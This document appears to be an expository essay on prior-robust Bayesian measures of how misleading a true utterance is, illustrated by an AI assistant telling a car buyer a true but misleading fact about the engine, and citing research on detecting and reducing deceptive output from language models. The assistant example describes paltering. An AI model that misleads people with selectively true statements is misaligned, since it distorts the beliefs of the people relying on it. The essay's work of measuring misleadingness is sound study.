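# Prior-robust measures of how misleading an utterance is

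## How a model reader is used to measure misleadingness

An utterance is misleading when it moves its audience's beliefs away from the truth, even if the utterance itself is true. For example, a seller who mentions only a car's one good feature may leave a buyer with a less accurate picture of the car than before. To measure how far an utterance misleads, a researcher can use a model reader, which is a simple mathematical description of an audience. It consists of a set of probabilities, representing what the audience believed beforehand, and a rule for revising them in response to the utterance. The researcher then checks whether the probability the model reader assigns to the truth goes up or down after the utterance.

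The person measuring how misleading an utterance is rarely knows what the audience believed beforehand, and different starting beliefs can give a different result. Statisticians call these starting beliefs the prior. A measure is prior-robust if its result still holds under reasonable changes to the prior. All such measures build on the same calculation for a single reader with a single prior.

### Lying and misleading

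*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2020) distinguishes lying from deception. It defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. An observer can identify a lie given a common language and the speaker's beliefs, without considering the audience. Deception consists in giving the audience inferior beliefs, so judging whether it has occurred requires a model of how the audience interprets what it hears.

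Lying and misleading can occur separately. Letters of recommendation often overstate a candidate's abilities, but if readers fully expect this and discount it, the letters contain lies that deceive nobody. People can also create a false impression with true statements, a practice that *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) calls paltering. Its pilot study found that paltering is common in negotiation, and its experiments showed that it can help negotiators claim value for themselves. A test for lies would not flag such statements, because they are true. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, covers how to detect statements that a language model itself believes to be false, and explicitly excludes statements that are misleading but true.

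Misleadingness in this sense depends on an utterance's effect, not the speaker's intent. A speaker who passes on an honest mistake can mislead as badly as one who means to deceive. Fallis and Lewis want an account of deception that covers insects as well as people. Their paper, *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, treats misleading as one part of deception and the sender's benefit from sending the signal as another. A misleadingness score measures only the first part, so a high score does not prove bad faith.

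### The reader's probabilities

Suppose a car model could be good, average or bad. These possibilities are the states, and the true state is average. A buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.4 to good, 0.4 to average and 0.2 to bad. These probabilities are the buyer's prior. The buyer then asks an AI assistant about the car model, and the assistant truthfully says "the engine has never needed replacing".

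The buyer also has expectations about what the assistant would say. The likelihood of an utterance in a given state is the probability, as the reader sees it, that the speaker would produce that utterance if that state held. For the engine sentence let the likelihoods be 0.9 if the car is good, 0.5 if it is average and 0.1 if it is bad. They do not have to add up to 1, since they are probabilities of one utterance under three different suppositions. Two things feed into each number: how often the sentence would be true of such a car, and how often the assistant would choose to mention it. (A pragmatic reader, who asks why the speaker chose this sentence over the alternatives, needs a fuller treatment of the second.)

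What matters for the measurement is how these likelihoods compare with the likelihood in the true state. Write L(s) for the likelihood in state s and t for the true state. The ratio against the truth is then

r(s) = L(s) / L(t).

For the engine sentence, r is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for good, 1 for average and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for bad. It is always 1 for the true state. A value above 1 means the reader would expect the utterance more in that false state than in the true one, so hearing it is evidence for the false state over the true one.

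Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, and in its odds form it uses r directly. Take any state s, and let P(s) be its prior probability and P(s | u) its posterior, the probability after the reader hears the utterance u. Then

P(s | u) / P(t | u) = r(s) × P(s) / P(t).

The new odds of a state against the truth are the old odds multiplied by r. Good starts as probable as average, and after the engine sentence it is 1.8 times as probable. Bad starts half as probable as average and ends up a tenth as probable.

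To turn odds back into probabilities, the reader first averages the utterance's likelihood over all the states, weighting each by its prior. The average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, which is the probability the buyer would have given beforehand to hearing this sentence. Each state's posterior is its prior times its likelihood, divided by 0.58.

| State | Prior | Likelihood | r | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
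|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Average (true) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The buyer has correctly learned that the car is probably not bad, but is now further from the truth, which is that the car is average. The probability the buyer gives to "average" has fallen from 0.40 to 0.34, because the probability of "good" rose by more than the probability of "bad" fell.

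### The score

The misleadingness score D puts a size on that fall. It is the logarithm, to base 2, of the true state's prior probability divided by its posterior probability:

D = log2 [ P(t) / P(t | u) ].

D is measured in bits. A score of 1 bit means that the utterance halved the probability the model reader assigns to the truth, and a score of −1 means that it doubled that probability. The utterance is misleading if D is positive, informative if D is negative, and neutral if D is zero.

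A short derivation gives a more useful form. By Bayes' rule the posterior of the true state is P(t) × L(t) divided by the average likelihood. Put that into the definition and P(t) cancels, leaving the average likelihood divided by L(t). But the average likelihood is the sum of P(s) × L(s) over all the states, and dividing each term by L(t) turns L(s) into r(s). So

D = log2 [ sum over all states of P(s) × r(s) ].

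D is the logarithm of the prior-weighted average of r, so the utterance misleads exactly when that average is above 1. For the engine sentence, the average is 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.16, and log2 of 1.16 is about 0.21 bits. Dividing 0.58 by 0.5 also gives 1.16, as does dividing 0.40 by the unrounded posterior of "average".

The formula separates the likelihoods, which enter only through r, from the prior, which enters only as weights. Someone who is confident about r but unsure of the prior can therefore see which part of the calculation is in doubt.

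D depends on the reader and the state of the world as well as the utterance. If the car had been good, the same sentence and prior would have raised the probability of the truth from 0.40 to 0.62, a score of about −0.63 bits. If the car had been bad, the probability of the truth would have dropped from 0.20 to 0.03, a score of about 2.5 bits.

A true sentence can get a positive score with some readers, but not with the credulous receiver Sobel describes. This reader takes a message about the states at its accepted meaning, rules out the states the message excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the message is true, r is 1 for every state it allows and 0 for every state it excludes. The weighted average of r therefore cannot exceed 1, so a true message never misleads this reader. A lie makes the reader rule out the true state, and D is infinite.

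This result does not apply to the engine sentence, because its literal content is only about the engine and the buyer infers the car's overall quality. A model reader who makes no such inferences will miss most paltering, which matters when researchers set up readers for AI systems. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a listener who applies Bayes' rule to a speaker's messages, much as the car buyer does, but who is deliberately naïve and takes whatever the speaker says about a feature to be true with a probability close to 1. A truthful speaker will hardly ever mislead such a listener about the stated feature, so any misleading has to come through what the listener concludes about something else.

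### Why only the true state counts

D does not depend on how the reader spreads probability among the false states. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a broader test, on which a signal also counts as misleading if it raises the probability of any false state. Fallis and Lewis reject this test with a shell game. A ball lies under one of three cups, each with probability one third. You lift the third cup and find it empty, so the probability for each of the other two rises to one half. One of those two is the wrong answer, so seeing the empty cup counts as misleading by Skyrms's test, even though it only ruled out a false possibility. D is log2(2/3), about −0.58 bits, so it sensibly does not count the empty cup as misleading.

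They also show that, under the broader test, two pieces of evidence can each count as misleading even when their combined effect does not. Suppose the first of three states is true, and the evidence moves a reader from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and then to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step raises the probability of a false state, so each counts as misleading, but together they raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones. With D, the steps score about −0.26 and −0.32 bits, and the overall change scores their sum. D scores always add up over a conversation because the posterior after one utterance is the prior for the next, so the intermediate probabilities cancel.

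D can rate a signal as informative even when it harms the receiver, as fireflies show. A female of the predatory genus *Photuris* imitates the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the males who come to it. When the mimicry was new, the flash misled males by making a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimicry, the flash raises the probability of mate and predator in the same proportion and rules out only the possibility that neither is near. D now counts the predator's flash as informative, though the male still gets eaten. Fallis and Lewis accept this conclusion. Zack M. Davis is less comfortable with it, and his forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a signal really stops being deceptive once its victims have adjusted to the deception. One can share his discomfort and still use D, as long as one doesn't treat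 it as a measure of harm. D doesn't take the receiver's decisions into account, and Sobel has a separate term, damage, for messages that lead the receiver to worse decisions than another message would have.

D is one of several ways to score accuracy. A popular alternative, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the reader's probabilities and the truth values, which are 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. The two scores can disagree. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, 2024) gives an example from the history of physics in which evidence eliminates a false hypothesis and raises the probability of the true one from 0.04 to 0.08, but the Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69.

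### Surprise at the truth

The same quantity appears in an informal discussion of deception on LessWrong, a forum where many writers on AI and rationality publish. The forum's *Deception* page defines the word in terms of intentionally misleading others. In a January 2026 post listed there, a writer using the name Mariven drops the requirement of intent. By Mariven's criterion, a speaker deceives someone if the speaker expects the statement to make that person more surprised to learn the truth, as the speaker understands it.

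Information theory measures surprise with surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a state's probability, so less likely states are more surprising. Before the engine sentence, the buyer's surprisal on learning that the car was average would have been 1.32 bits. Afterwards, it would have been 1.54 bits. The increase, calculated before rounding, is 0.21 bits, which is D. D equals this increase exactly because the logarithm of prior over posterior is the surprisal after the utterance minus the surprisal before it. So for a speaker who knows the true state and has an accurate picture of the reader, an utterance makes the reader more surprised by the truth exactly when D is positive. A speaker who is unsure of either has to average D over the possibilities, and the criterion is whether that average is positive.

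Mariven's first attempt at a definition depended on whether the speaker expects the statement to widen the gap between the listener's beliefs and the speaker's own. This gives the wrong answer when a patient describes some strange symptoms to a cardiologist. The patient expects the cardiologist to become confident of a diagnosis that the patient, knowing no cardiology, does not consider likely. The gap between their beliefs will widen, but the patient does not expect the cardiologist to end up further from the truth, and nobody would call an honest list of symptoms deceptive. Measuring the listener's surprise at the truth avoids this error. D likewise measures against the state that actually holds, whatever the speaker thinks.

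### Compared with what?

D compares the reader's beliefs after the utterance with the same reader's beliefs before it. Sobel's own definition instead depends on whether the speaker had another message available that would have left the audience closer to the truth. He considers the prior as a baseline but sees two shortcomings. A message could count as deceptive even if it had no influence on beliefs, and every message available to a speaker could count as deceptive.

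Neither problem arises if the model reader applies Bayes' rule consistently and the speaker can send any message the reader considers possible, including silence. In each state, the likelihoods of all the possible messages add up to 1. If the reader's beliefs are the same whatever the message, they must equal the prior, so D is zero. The messages also can't all be less likely in the true state than they are on average, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so at least one message has a D of zero or below.

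A real difference remains over partial disclosure. If the assistant had told a credulous buyer only that the car is not bad, the buyer's probability that the car is average would have risen from 0.4 to 0.5, giving a D of about −0.32 bits. Sobel would count this as deceptive, since the assistant could have said that the car is average. Fallis and Lewis would not, because they distinguish misleading someone from failing to improve that person's beliefs as much as one could. D is consistent with Fallis and Lewis's view, since it counts a partial disclosure as misleading only if what the speaker says moves the reader's beliefs away from the truth.

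To use any of these definitions, someone has to decide which reader to model. The same question arises in consumer law. The US Federal Trade Commission, according to Sobel's account of its guidelines, judges a practice from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably. Sobel points out that "reasonable" could mean credulous or fully rational, and that different practices would count as deceptive in each case. Even a fully rational consumer has to start from some prior, and reasonable consumers can start from different ones. For example, one car buyer may have read good reviews of the model, while another may have heard complaints from a neighbour.

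## How a wrong prior changes the verdict

A model reader's prior is wrong if it differs from what the actual reader believed, whether or not that belief was sensible. If a buyer thinks that nearly every car is good, a model of that buyer should start from the same belief, even if it is mistaken.

A wrong prior can reverse the verdict, so that an utterance that informed the reader counts as misleading, or the other way round. It can also leave the verdict right but make the score too large or too small. Finally, it can reverse a ranking, so that the less misleading of two utterances gets the higher score. Rankings need their own method, which comes later. A related problem arises in experimental design, where *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that when a researcher's model is wrong, the experiments ranked as most informative can do harm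 by producing confident but incorrect conclusions.

### Three buyers and one sentence

Suppose three buyers hear that the car's engine has never needed replacing. The car is average. The buyers use the same likelihoods as before (0.9 for a good car, 0.5 for an average one, 0.1 for a bad one) and differ only in their priors.

| Reader | Prior (good, average, bad) | Weighted average of r | Posterior for "average" | D in bits |
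|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.21 | +0.49 |
| Neutral reader | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pessimist | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.74 |

The optimist and the pessimist both began by giving the truth a probability of 0.30. The sentence misleads the optimist and informs the pessimist. To see why, subtract 1 from the weighted average of r. The true state drops out, because its r is 1, and each false state contributes its prior probability times r − 1:

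weighted average of r − 1 = 0.8 × P(good) − 0.8 × P(bad).

So the sentence misleads exactly those buyers who thought "good" more likely than "bad". It moves probability away from "bad" and towards "good". The pessimist had put a lot of probability on "bad", and much of it moved to the truth. The optimist had put little on "bad", so "good" gained probability at the expense of the truth.

The prior probability of the true state doesn't affect the sign of the score. It only limits how much probability is left for the false states, and so how large the score can be. A buyer with the prior (0.08, 0.90, 0.02) also thinks the car is more likely to be good than bad, but the sentence misleads that buyer by only 0.07 bits. Someone surveying buyers to settle the verdict should therefore ask whether they think the car is more likely to be good or bad, not how likely it is to be average.

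The even balance between good and bad comes from these particular likelihoods, since 0.5 is halfway between 0.9 and 0.1. If the likelihood for a good car were 0.6, r for "good" would be 1.2, and the two weights would be 0.2 and 0.8. The sentence would then mislead only buyers who thought a good car was more than four times as likely as a bad one. It would still mislead the optimist, but not the buyer with the prior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

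Two buyers can react in opposite ways to the same sentence even if both reason correctly. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that correct belief revision can produce some cases in which two people with opposing beliefs see the same data and both become more confident. In earlier simulations, reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), they found this pattern to be relatively common within the class of Bayesian models they considered. The car buyers show a milder version, in which both raise the odds of good against bad, but one becomes more confident that the car is average and the other less. Each applies Bayes' rule correctly, so a measurer can't discard either verdict as the product of faulty reasoning.

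### Who lost the most?

Even when a wrong prior can't change the verdict, it can greatly change the size of the score. Suppose now that the car is bad and that buyers have ruled out "average", leaving only good and bad. The engine sentence is then nine times as likely in the false state as in the true one. The three buyers below give the true state different prior probabilities.

| Prior on the truth | Posterior | Loss in percentage points | D in bits |
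|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 40.0 | 2.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 7.3 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.9 | 3.16 |

The sentence misleads all three buyers. Measured in percentage points, the effect is largest for the undecided buyer and smallest for the one who was already almost sure the car was good, but measured in bits, it is largest for the buyer who was almost sure.

The loss in points is largest for a prior of 0.75, which falls to 0.25. D keeps rising as the prior on the truth shrinks, and approaches log2 of 9, or 3.17 bits. Both scales are valid, but points are closer to what matters for a buyer making an ordinary decision, because a drop from 1% to 0.1% will rarely change what anyone does. Bits measure how much evidence it would take to reverse the drop, and a buyer at 0.1% needs much more evidence than one at 1%.

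Philosophers of science face the same difficulty in measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, points out that they use several non-equivalent measures, so many of their arguments depend on an unstated choice between them. One is the log-likelihood measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that this measure is the only good candidate for an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, as they do in degrees Celsius.

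This measure is independent of the prior when there are two states, but not when there are three. In the two-state example, it gives a loss of 3.17 bits for every buyer, because the odds on the truth fall by a factor of nine whatever they were to begin with. With three states, the likelihood of the engine sentence if the car is not average depends on how the reader divides the remaining probability between good and bad. It is 0.79 for the optimist and 0.21 for the pessimist, compared with 0.5 if the car is average. The verdict therefore still depends on the prior, and the sentence counts as 0.65 bits of evidence against the truth for the optimist and 1.22 bits in its favour for the pessimist.

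### The size of the error

Suppose the measurer uses a prior p, but the reader actually holds a prior q. Write A(p) for the utterance's average likelihood under p, and A(q) for its average likelihood under q. D is the logarithm of the average likelihood divided by L(t), the likelihood in the true state. The error is therefore

D(p) − D(q) = log2 [ A(p) / L(t) ] − log2 [ A(q) / L(t) ] = log2 [ A(p) / A(q) ].

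L(t) cancels, so the error is the same whichever state is true. The engine sentence has an average likelihood of 0.70 for the optimist, 0.50 for the neutral reader and 0.30 for the pessimist. If the car is average, a measurer who gives every reader the prior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which makes the average likelihood 0.58, will report 0.21 bits for all three. That is 0.27 bits too low for the optimist and 0.95 bits too high for the pessimist, whom the sentence informed rather than misled.

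The formula also limits the size of the error. An average likelihood always lies between the lowest and highest likelihoods, so the error for the engine sentence can't exceed log2(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits. If an utterance's likelihoods all lay between 0.4 and 0.5, a wrong prior could change the score by at most 0.32 bits.

A wrong prior can cause a large error in the score without changing the verdict. In the two-state example, a measurer who assumes a prior of 0.50 for the buyer, whose actual prior is 0.99, overstates the score by 2.21 bits but still correctly calls the sentence misleading. Assuming the prior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the neutral reader causes an error of only 0.21 bits, but it leads the measurer to call a neutral utterance misleading.

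### A safety test for the verdict

Robust Bayesian analysis is the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs (Berger, *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*). A simple test of the verdict's sensitivity to the prior needs only the likelihoods and a rough idea of how far off the prior might be.

A change of prior can reverse the verdict only by carrying the average likelihood from one side of L(t) to the other. To measure the change, take the total variation distance between the two priors, TV(p, q). This is the smallest amount of probability that one would have to move between states to turn p into q, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. Moving a given amount of probability has the greatest effect when it all goes from the state with the highest likelihood to the state with the lowest, or the reverse. The average likelihood therefore changes by at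 most the distance times the spread of the likelihoods, meaning the highest minus the lowest. The verdict stands if

| A(p) − L(t) | > TV(p, q) × (highest likelihood − lowest likelihood).

For the prior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the gap on the left is 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, and the spread is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dividing the gap by the spread gives a safe distance of 0.1, so any reader whose prior is less than 0.1 away gets the same verdict. The safe distance cannot be larger, because moving 0.1 of probability from good to bad gives the prior (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), for which the average likelihood is 0.50 and D is zero.

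Few people could claim to know a stranger's opinion of a car to within ten percentage points, so the finding that the engine sentence is misleading should carry little weight without some evidence about what buyers believed. A measurer who started from the optimist's prior would have a larger safe distance, 0.25.

A prior can fail the test and still give the right verdict. The optimist's prior is 0.2 away from the prior (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), twice the safe distance, but gives the same verdict because the difference makes the sentence more misleading. The safe distance can also be far too small. If the car were good, the test would give a safe distance of 0.4, even though no prior could make the sentence misleading, because the sentence is more likely in the true state than in any other. Verdicts of this kind are prior-free. A verdict's breakdown point is the smallest departure from the prior that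 changes the verdict, and it depends on which kinds of departure are allowed.

### Readers who are wrong about the world

So far, a wrong prior has meant one that misdescribes the reader. The reader's own prior can also be wrong about the world, and economists and statisticians have studied what information is worth to people in that position. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, gives the example of a British driver at a German parking garage with two gates. The entrance is on the right in 80% of garages, but the driver believes the figure is 20%. The driver's payoff is 1 for choosing the correct gate and 0 otherwise.

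A driver with accurate beliefs would average 0.8 without the signs and 1 with them, so the signs are worth 0.2. The British driver would average only 0.2 without them. If the British driver can read German, the signs are worth 0.8, because they prevent the false belief from lowering the score. But if the British driver confuses the words for entrance and exit, the signs are worth −0.2. The wrong prior made the signs more valuable, and the harm came from misreading them, which is a mistake about the likelihoods.

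A similar result holds for D averaged over everything a speaker might say. With a logarithmic score, Braghieri writes the value of a signal as the information an accurate reader would get, plus the error in the reader's prior, minus the average error that remains after the signal. If the reader applies Bayes' rule with the right likelihoods, the remaining error is on average no larger than the initial error, so the reader gains at least as much as an accurate reader would.

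Suppose the three kinds of car are equally common, and the assistant either mentions the engine, as often as buyers expect, or says nothing. The neutral reader, whose prior matches these frequencies, gains 0.35 bits on average, and the optimist gains 0.48. When the car is average, the optimist loses 0.49 bits from the engine sentence but gains 0.74 from silence. A verdict that one utterance is misleading is therefore not a reason to stop listening to the speaker.

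This reassurance applies to accuracy as D measures it, but not to every decision a reader might make. Suppose half of all cars are good, and a mechanic gives a favourable opinion of 60% of good cars and 40% of bad ones. A buyer who starts at 0.70 for "good" rises to 0.78 after a favourable opinion, but the true probability is then 0.60. If a car is worth buying only when its true probability of being good is above 0.75, the opinion leads the buyer to make a bad purchase. Braghieri's results for two states and two signals imply that some decision like this exists whenever a reader has the right likelihoods and a wrong prior, unless the signal settles the question completely.

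*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) gives a more general condition for an experimenter who gathers data for someone else to act on by a fixed rule. When the rule depends only on the experimenter's posterior, more informative data never hurts if and only if the expected loss is a concave function of that posterior, meaning that the loss at a weighted average of two beliefs is never below the same weighted average of their losses. A reader whose only fault is a wrong prior meets this condition under a logarithmic score, because the loss is the sum of an entropy, a linear term and the logarithm of a linear term, all of which are concave. The car buyer does not meet it, because the expected loss jumps at the point where the buyer decides to buy.

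The effect also depends on which belief is wrong. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fully rational doctor who sees a computer's prediction of a patient's survival and then chooses between two doses. When the doctor was wrong only about how well the treatment works, the prediction corrected the mistake and patients did better. When the doctor was wrong only about the doses that patients in the training data had received, some versions of the mistake meant that seeing the prediction left patients worse off than seeing none. A forecast of two months to live is a reason to try a heavier treatment if past patients had light doses, but not if they already had the heaviest one.

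A belief about where a message came from changes how likely the message seems in each state, so it affects D through the likelihoods. The safety test holds the likelihoods fixed, so it doesn't protect against mistakes in that belief.

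## Utterances that mislead every reader, and utterances that mislead some

The safety test needs a rough idea of how far the measurer's prior might be from the reader's, but some verdicts don't. If the car is bad, the likelihoods alone show that the engine sentence makes the truth less probable for every buyer who wasn't already certain.

### A test that uses only the likelihoods

Hold the likelihoods fixed, and suppose that the utterance has some chance of occurring in the true state. Then:

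- The utterance never raises the probability of the truth, under any prior, exactly when r is at least 1 in every state.
- It never lowers the probability of the truth, under any prior, exactly when r is at most 1 in every state.
- If r is above 1 in one state and below 1 in another, the utterance misleads some readers and informs others.

D is the logarithm of the prior-weighted average of r, so if r is at least 1 everywhere, the average is at least 1 and D can't be negative. Conversely, suppose r is below 1 in some false state s, and take a reader who divides all belief equally between s and the truth. This reader's average is (1 + r(s))/2, which is below 1, so the utterance raises the probability of the truth. So if an utterance never raises that probability for any reader, r is at least 1 in every false state. The same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the claim for r at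 most 1. When r is above 1 in one false state and below 1 in another, the utterance lowers the probability of the truth for a reader who divides belief between the first state and the truth, and raises it for one who does the same with the second.

These readers are extreme because they have ruled out every state but two. But a reader who gives the other states a tiny probability gets almost the same average and the same verdict.

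"Never raises" also covers utterances that make no difference to some readers. For an utterance to be misleading whatever the reader's prior, r must be above 1 in every false state. If r is exactly 1 in one of them, a reader who considers only that state and the true one possible learns nothing from the utterance.

With two states, only one is false, so there is only one value of r to check. If r is above 1, the utterance misleads every reader who has any doubt, and if r is below 1, the utterance informs all of them. The prior therefore affects the size of the score but not its sign.

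With three or more states, r is above 1 in every false state only if the true state has the lowest likelihood of all. An utterance therefore misleads every reader when the truth is the state in which they would least expect to hear it, and informs every reader when the truth is the state in which they would most expect it. For the engine sentence, the three buyers from the previous section get these scores:

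| True state | r (good, average, bad) | Optimist's D | Neutral reader's D | Pessimist's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 0.56, 0.11 | −0.36 | −0.85 | −1.58 |
| Average | 1.8, 1, 0.2 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Bad | 9, 5, 1 | +2.81 | +2.32 | +1.58 |

The verdicts for good and bad cars depend only on the order of the likelihoods. A measurer can reach them by knowing that buyers expect the sentence most from a good car and least from a bad one, without knowing the exact values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

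Verdicts that hold for every prior become rarer as the states are divided more finely. If buyers graded cars from 1 to 10, and the sentence were more likely at each higher grade, it would mislead every reader only about a car of grade 1 and inform every reader only about a car of grade 10. For the eight grades in between, the verdict would depend on the reader's prior.

### Which way an estimate moves

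A seller's remark can raise every buyer's opinion of a car without moving every buyer further from the truth. If we score a bad car 0, an average car 1 and a good car 2, each buyer's estimate is the average score weighted by that buyer's probabilities. A theorem in economics implies that the engine sentence raises every buyer's estimate, whatever their prior.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, wanted a way to represent good news in economic models, so that, for instance, good news about a company would raise its share price. He calls one signal more favourable than another if its posterior is higher for every prior that does not put all its weight on one state. "Higher" here means first-order stochastic dominance: for every cut-off on the scale, the posterior gives at least as much probability to the values above the cut-off, and for some cut-off it gives more. Milgrom proved that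 signal x is more favourable than signal y exactly when, for every pair of states,

L(x | higher state) / L(x | lower state) > L(y | higher state) / L(y | lower state).

A neutral signal is equally likely in every state, so its ratio is always 1. Good news is a signal more favourable than a neutral one, so its likelihood rises with every step up the scale. The engine sentence is good news because its likelihood rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9.

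This is because, for any cut-off, the sentence is more likely in every state above it than in any state below it. The average likelihood is therefore higher above the cut-off than below, however the reader spreads probability within each side. By Bayes' rule, reading the sentence raises the reader's odds that the state is above the cut-off.

If the car is average, the true score is 1, and the same upward push has different effects on the three buyers.

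| Reader | Estimate before | Estimate after | Probability of "average" before | Probability of "average" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.50 | 1.76 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Neutral reader | 1.00 | 1.53 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pessimist | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The utterance raises the optimist's estimate, which was already too high, but brings the pessimist's estimate, which was too low, close to the truth. The direction of the change is enough to tell whether a reader was misled only when the truth lies at one end of the scale. If the car is bad, for example, raising any reader's estimate moves it away from the truth.

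The neutral reader is the hard case. D is zero because the probability of "average" stays at one third, but the reader's estimate of the grade, which was exactly right, is now half a grade too high. D ignores the shift of most of the probability on "bad" to "good". The Brier score, which penalises concentrating probability on one false state, worsens from 0.67 to 0.81. I would not call the sentence harmless to a buyer who is about to make an offer based on that estimate, but "average" is as good a bet as before for someone betting on the exact grade at even stakes.

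The two standards can conflict. For a buyer with the prior (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), the sentence raises the probability of "average" from 0.35 to 0.36, so it is slightly informative as measured by D, but it also moves the buyer's estimate from 0.95, which is nearly right, to 1.49. When states are ordered and readers act on an estimate, it makes sense to report the change in the estimate alongside D.

An utterance can also mislead every reader without moving all their estimates in the same direction. Suppose the assistant remarks that owners have strong feelings about this model, and buyers think the likelihood of this remark is 0.6 if the car is good, 0.2 if it is average and 0.6 if it is bad. For an average car, r is 3 in both false states, so the remark misleads every reader. The optimist's estimate rises from 1.50 to 1.63 and the pessimist's falls from 0.50 to 0.38. The neutral reader's estimate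 stays at the correct value of 1, but the probability they assign to "average" drops from 0.33 to 0.14.

### When higher praise is worse news

Milgrom's condition concerns likelihoods, and an utterance's flattering sound is a poor guide to them. If higher signals don't always have higher likelihood ratios, then for some prior a higher signal doesn't give a higher posterior. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior* (Chambers and Healy, 2011) proves the stronger result that for any prior that covers a limited range and leaves some doubt, there is a kind of signal for which a lower reading gives a higher posterior. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) gives a version of the proof in which one kind of signal works for all priors on the same range.

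To apply Heinsalu's construction to cars, put quality on a scale from 0 (bad) through 0.5 (average) to 1 (good). An inspector's rating is the car's quality plus an error between 0 and 2. Small errors are the most common: the likelihood falls steadily from 1 for no error to 1/3 for an error of 1, and then stays at 1/3. (These are densities, since the error can take any value in the range.)

A rating of 2 gives an error of 1 if the car is good, 1.5 if it is average and 2 if it is bad. The likelihood is 1/3 in all three cases, so the buyer learns nothing. A rating of 1 gives errors of 0, 0.5 and 1, with likelihoods of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, so it is good news for every buyer and better news than a rating of 2.

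The errors are ordinary in that they have a single peak and don't depend on the car, but they span a range twice as wide as that of quality. Heinsalu shows that if quality can take any value in an interval, and the errors span a range no wider than that interval, no pair of ratings can produce this reversal. In that case, either the higher rating rules out some low qualities that the lower one allows, or the lower rating rules out some high qualities that the higher one allows.

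A number stated by an unbiased speaker can also move an estimate away from that number. Suppose a buyer thinks an old car is worth either nothing, with probability 0.7, or $10,000, and so values it at $3,000. An appraiser whose errors are equally likely in either direction, with large ones rarer than small ones, puts it at $4,000, which is closer to nothing than to $10,000. If an error of $4,000 is twice as likely as one of $6,000, the buyer's valuation drops to about $1,760. *Updating Toward the Signal*, also by Chambers and Healy, shows that an estimate will move towards an unbiased signal if the prior and the errors are both symmetric with a single peak, but this buyer's prior has two peaks.

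### Skyrms's definition and the assumption of equal priors

Under Skyrms's test, raising the probability of any false state is also misleading. The test agrees with D about which utterances mislead every reader, namely those with r above 1 in every false state. For a reader who is considering only the truth and one false state, one probability can rise only if the other falls, so the two tests always give the same result.

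They differ on which utterances are safe for every reader. When there are at least two false states, an utterance passes Skyrms's test under every prior only if r is the same in all of them and no greater than 1. If r were higher in one false state than in another, a reader with nearly all their probability on those two would become more confident in the one with the higher r.

The engine sentence shows how strict Skyrms's test is. If the car is good, D counts the sentence as informative for every buyer. For the pessimist, it raises the probability of "good" from 0.10 to 0.30, but it also raises "average" from 0.30 to 0.50, so it fails Skyrms's test. For the optimist, the same true sentence about the same car lowers the probability of both false states. It is hard to see why the pessimist should count as misled when their probability for the truth has tripled. Fallis and Lewis note that Skyrms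 elsewhere measures the distance between sets of probabilities in a way that, applied here, would make only the true state's probability matter, which would agree with D.

Fallis and Lewis assume for simplicity in their examples that all states are equally likely. They remark that the framework does not require this assumption, but some of their verdicts depend on it.

| Example | r in the false states | Verdict with equal priors | Same verdict for every prior? |
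|---|---|---|---|
| Shell game: ball under the first cup, third cup empty | second cup 1, third cup 0 | Not misleading | Yes |
| Evidence in two steps: first step | 1 and 0.5 | Not misleading | Yes |
| Evidence in two steps: second step | 0.5 and 1 | Not misleading | Yes |
| Signal with two types of sender | 2 | Misleading | Yes |
| Signal with three types of sender | 3.5 and 0 | Misleading | No |

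In the shell game, you are certain to find the third cup empty whether the ball is under the first or the second, so r never exceeds 1. The same holds whenever evidence only eliminates false states. Skyrms's opposite verdict is almost as stable, since anyone who gave some probability to both the second and third cups will now give more to the second. Changing the prior therefore can't settle the disagreement.

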